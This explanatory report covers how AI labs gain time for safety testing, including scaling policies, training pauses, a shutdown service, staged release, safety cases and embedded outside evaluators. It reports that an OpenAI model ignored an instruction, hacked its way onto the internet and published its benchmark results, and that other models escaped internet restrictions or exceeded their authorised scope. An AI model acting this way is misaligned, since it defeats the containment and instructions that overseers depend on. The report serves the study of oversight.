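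Anthropic specified the size of its buffer in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. It aimed to set its warning levels about a sixfold increase in effective compute below the danger level. If a model narrowly passed one round of tests, its effective compute could therefore increase fourfold before the next round, and by another 50 per cent while the testers worked, before it reached the danger level.

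In version 2 (October 2024), Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but doubled the other interval to six months' worth of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. It said the three-month schedule had pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. It also asked testers to forecast how much results might improve before the next full round.

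Under version 3.4, in force since July 2026, the main assessment follows the calendar, with a Risk Report every three to six months. This keeps assessments from getting too old, but it doesn't limit how much a model can improve in six months. The Federation of American Scientists had already judged the early policies of both Anthropic and OpenAI "insufficiently conservative".

### Applying safeguards before the result is clear

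A company can apply safeguards whenever it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, so that an ambiguous test result doesn't delay the launch.

In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology and switched on the matching safeguards. It did so without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Bloomberg reported that by December 2025 OpenAI was assuming its new models could pose a "high" risk and was strengthening them for defensive cybersecurity work.

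OpenAI took the same approach to Astra one level higher. The table shows how the classification, the release and the year's pauses fitted together.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI says it cannot rule out that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity, and pauses Astra work that doesn't meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release; its largest planned run is still on hold |
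| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run for future versions of Astra |
| 1 September | OpenAI classifies Astra as Critical and declares its safeguards sufficient |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins to release Astra in stages |
| 20 September | A model in training gets around its internet restrictions, and OpenAI stops training and evaluating its most capable models |
| 28 September | The press reports that OpenAI has shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
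| 1 October | Training resumes |

Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* reports that OpenAI tightened security around Astra before reaching a final classification. The company isolated test environments, restricted network access and improved protection for the model's weights. It also planned to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate Astra's cyber capabilities before the release.

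For a High model in 2026, OpenAI could reuse much of what it had built for earlier models, but for a Critical one it had to build much of the protection while the work that needed it was paused. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that some Astra workloads were still on hold eleven days after the warning.

Precaution also shifts some of the testing to safeguards. Once a company assumes that a model is dangerous, it has to show that its safeguards work, which takes jailbreak tests, monitoring trials and people to carry out the attacks in both. And if a company treats every new model as High, the label no longer shows how capable a particular model is, so testers still need to measure its capabilities to notice if it reaches Critical.

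### Releasing to fewer people first

In a limited release, the company gives a model to a small group while it continues testing. OpenAI mentioned in 2023 that restricting deployment to "trusted parties" could lower a model's risk grade. It held back GPT-4o's voice feature in 2024, and it started Astra's release with a limited set of organisations.

Releasing the riskiest functions to a few known customers first gives the company more time to test them without delaying the whole product. The company can also watch these customers more closely than the general public, and withdraw access if something goes wrong. But a small group will miss behaviours that appear once in many thousands of uses, and it may use the model more cautiously than the public will. If the company has already promised a date for the wider release, the limited stage can come under the same time pressure as the tests did.

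Staff are often the first such group. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on a problem for a long time. The model's persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions, and staff saw kinds of failure that the pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests.

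The episode is good evidence that supervised use can reveal things that tests miss. It also shows why internal use shouldn't be treated as a harmless trial. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, compared such incidents to a new aeroplane falling on bystanders during a test flight.

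Limiting access does little to reduce risks that come from the model's own actions rather than from the number of people who use it. Transformer adds that staff sometimes work with "helpful-only" versions, so the smallest group of users may have the most dangerous version. A company that uses limited release to gain testing time therefore has to test containment before any employee gets access.

### Stopping the clock

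The most direct way to get more testing time is to pause training. OpenAI did this twice in the summer and autumn of 2026, but a pause in training does not necessarily mean more testing, as these pauses show.

OpenAI's August pause followed the attack on Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then assessed workloads one by one before restarting them. During the two-week break in reinforcement learning, staff strengthened and attacked the research environments and extended monitoring to more activity. OpenAI also ran smaller training runs and evaluations, which gave it evidence of how its models behaved before it restarted the largest run.

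In September, OpenAI paused evaluation as well as training, because the model that got around its restrictions had done so in a research environment. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome. Such a pause can make later tests safer, but testers can't test the most capable models while it lasts.

OpenAI also changed the system for stopping models. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes a central service called Control Room, which gives every research task an identity. The software that runs a model needs the service's permission before it returns an answer. If staff or a monitoring model stops a task, the service denies permission, and the model stops returning answers within 35 seconds. If the service fails, no requests go through until it works again, though in November OpenAI had applied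 that setting only to frontier research. When training resumed in October, OpenAI had disconnected the models from the internet.

With Control Room, staff can briefly pause one suspicious task and investigate it without shutting down the whole cluster, so they have less reason to let a doubtful case run.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to what a preparedness process is for. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped plans for a public release in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI cited it as a model it had held back. The tests evidently affected a launch, which the GPT-4o case could not show because that model passed. The decision was easier than it would have been in 2024, since OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on sale and could keep selling it instead.

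Help Net Security reports that OpenAI faced "significant costs and delays to frontier research", substantial engineering work, and an estimated 20 per cent increase in computing power for the activity its monitoring system covers. OpenAI has not said how much money or progress it lost.

Outsiders can verify even less. They can see that GPT-6.1 Astra did not come out in October, but not what the tests found, whether a training cluster is idle, or how many exceptions the company allowed. The accounts of both pauses come largely from OpenAI, which benefits from appearing careful, although it also had to admit the embarrassing incidents that led to them.

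### A safety review at each stage

In November 2026, OpenAI described a process in which a model gets a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. If the process works, the company no longer leaves every question to the last week before release, because by then it should already know whether the model can get out of a sandbox and how it behaved when staff used it.

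Each stage needs different evidence because the model can do different damage at each one. During research, the main protection is containment. According to ITHome, once a model is in internal use, staff may give it access to the wider internet, Slack (the company's internal messaging system), code and other infrastructure, so OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on live monitoring. An external release adds many users, some of whom will try to misuse the model.

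OpenAI wants the evidence for these reviews presented as safety cases, which Google DeepMind requires for its highest capability levels. Aviation and nuclear power also use them. In September, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but called full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

The guidelines it published then are fairly concrete. As The Indian Express reports, OpenAI recommends:

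- penalising models that exploit flaws in their training tasks;
- tracking whether models recognise tests, with set levels at which a run may not continue;
- storing records of what agents do where nobody can alter them;
- monitoring runs live, with alerts that can pause a run automatically.

These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external release. By November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for any research task in which a model acts as an agent, according to The Insider. An approved safety case can still be poor, and OpenAI both writes and approves it.

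The reviews also require staff and time, and OpenAI admits that they slow releases down. But they move most of the work earlier, when a delay does not threaten an announced launch date. A company could still rush three reviews as easily as one, and OpenAI has published no minimum time for any of them.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside testers have usually worked with a model for a week or two, through whatever access the company gave them. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company with access similar to that of employees. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

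Such evaluators can read training records, talk to the people who built the model and learn the company's software long before a launch. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives another reason: some evidence about risk is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, so the company wants outsiders to examine it and report their conclusions.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR this access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report and needs approval to publish.

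A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo will study models that might secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will study behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

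| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Broad access, close to that of the internal risk teams | A defined subject for each assessor |
| Known size or length | Six people | Apollo: six people for four months; Transluce: six weeks |
| Notable limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No internal Slack; Apollo's contacts with staff need advance approval |
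| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly | OpenAI can redact confidential material before publication |

OpenAI's programme falls well short of Altman's pledge. In a report for NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Huo (2026) called the pilot much more restrictive than the promised "employee level" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. This may well deter employees with complaints about the company from making contact.

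Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, accused the company of quietly retreating from an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. The reply is partly reasonable, but Anthropic had already given METR broader access without waiting for a standard.

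Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, as thezvi explains. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. These protections are useful, but readers who learn that OpenAI refused to confirm something still won't know what it was.

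Another concern is independence, since both companies choose their own evaluators. Reuters reported that both had also sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. thezvi relays a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before appointing it. Goodfire reportedly declined, but an evaluator is less independent if the company has tried to buy it.

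Most of this work isn't tied to a release, which is the larger problem for testing time. Apollo's four months are long compared with the usual week or two, but OpenAI has not promised to delay a launch until Apollo finishes. METR's first assessment covers a training run. This may help METR understand a later release candidate, but it doesn't give METR more days to test that candidate. Transluce hopes to do a further assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with information on how test results affect release decisions. None of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety procedures, and thezvi considers checking this the main purpose of an embedded evaluator.

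### What competitors do to the timetable

Most ways of gaining testing time mean that the company's model reaches the market later. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, reports that OpenAI said its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it paused without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the start of training on new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any safety incidents. A delay hurts a company less if its rivals also stop, but neither company announced its delay as part of a joint one.

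Competitors can also affect the safeguards themselves. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also announce the change, judge that it adds no meaningful risk overall, and share information to show that it is still more protective than the rival.

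The reasoning is that strict safeguards achieve less if an attacker can use a rival's model instead. That is partly true, but two weakly protected models can be worse than one. Suppose the rival's safeguards block 60 per cent of dangerous requests and OpenAI's block 95 per cent. If the safeguards fail independently, an attacker who tries both models gets past at least one set of safeguards 43 per cent of the time. If OpenAI then relaxes its safeguards until they block 61 per cent, they are still stricter than the rival's, but the attacker now succeeds 63 per cent of the time.

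In this example, the requirement to stay ahead of the rival barely constrains OpenAI, so only the judgement about overall risk could prevent the change. OpenAI's leadership makes that judgement on the SAG's advice, when the company has a commercial reason to find the change acceptable. If the same requests get past both models, the added risk is smaller and the case for relaxing is stronger, but OpenAI would have to test its rival's safeguards to know whether they do. The clause covers only safeguards, so it doesn't let OpenAI shorten its tests because a competitor has done so, though choosing a launch date to match a competitor's can also shorten them.

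Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, have proposed common standards so that careful developers don't fall behind. They want companies to show that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit. InfoCom notes that they did not specify who would enforce the limits or what role governments would have.

The proposal also depends on measuring capability the same way everywhere. OpenAI favours *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, combined with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published figures for its models, but they come from its internal code and nobody outside the company can check them.
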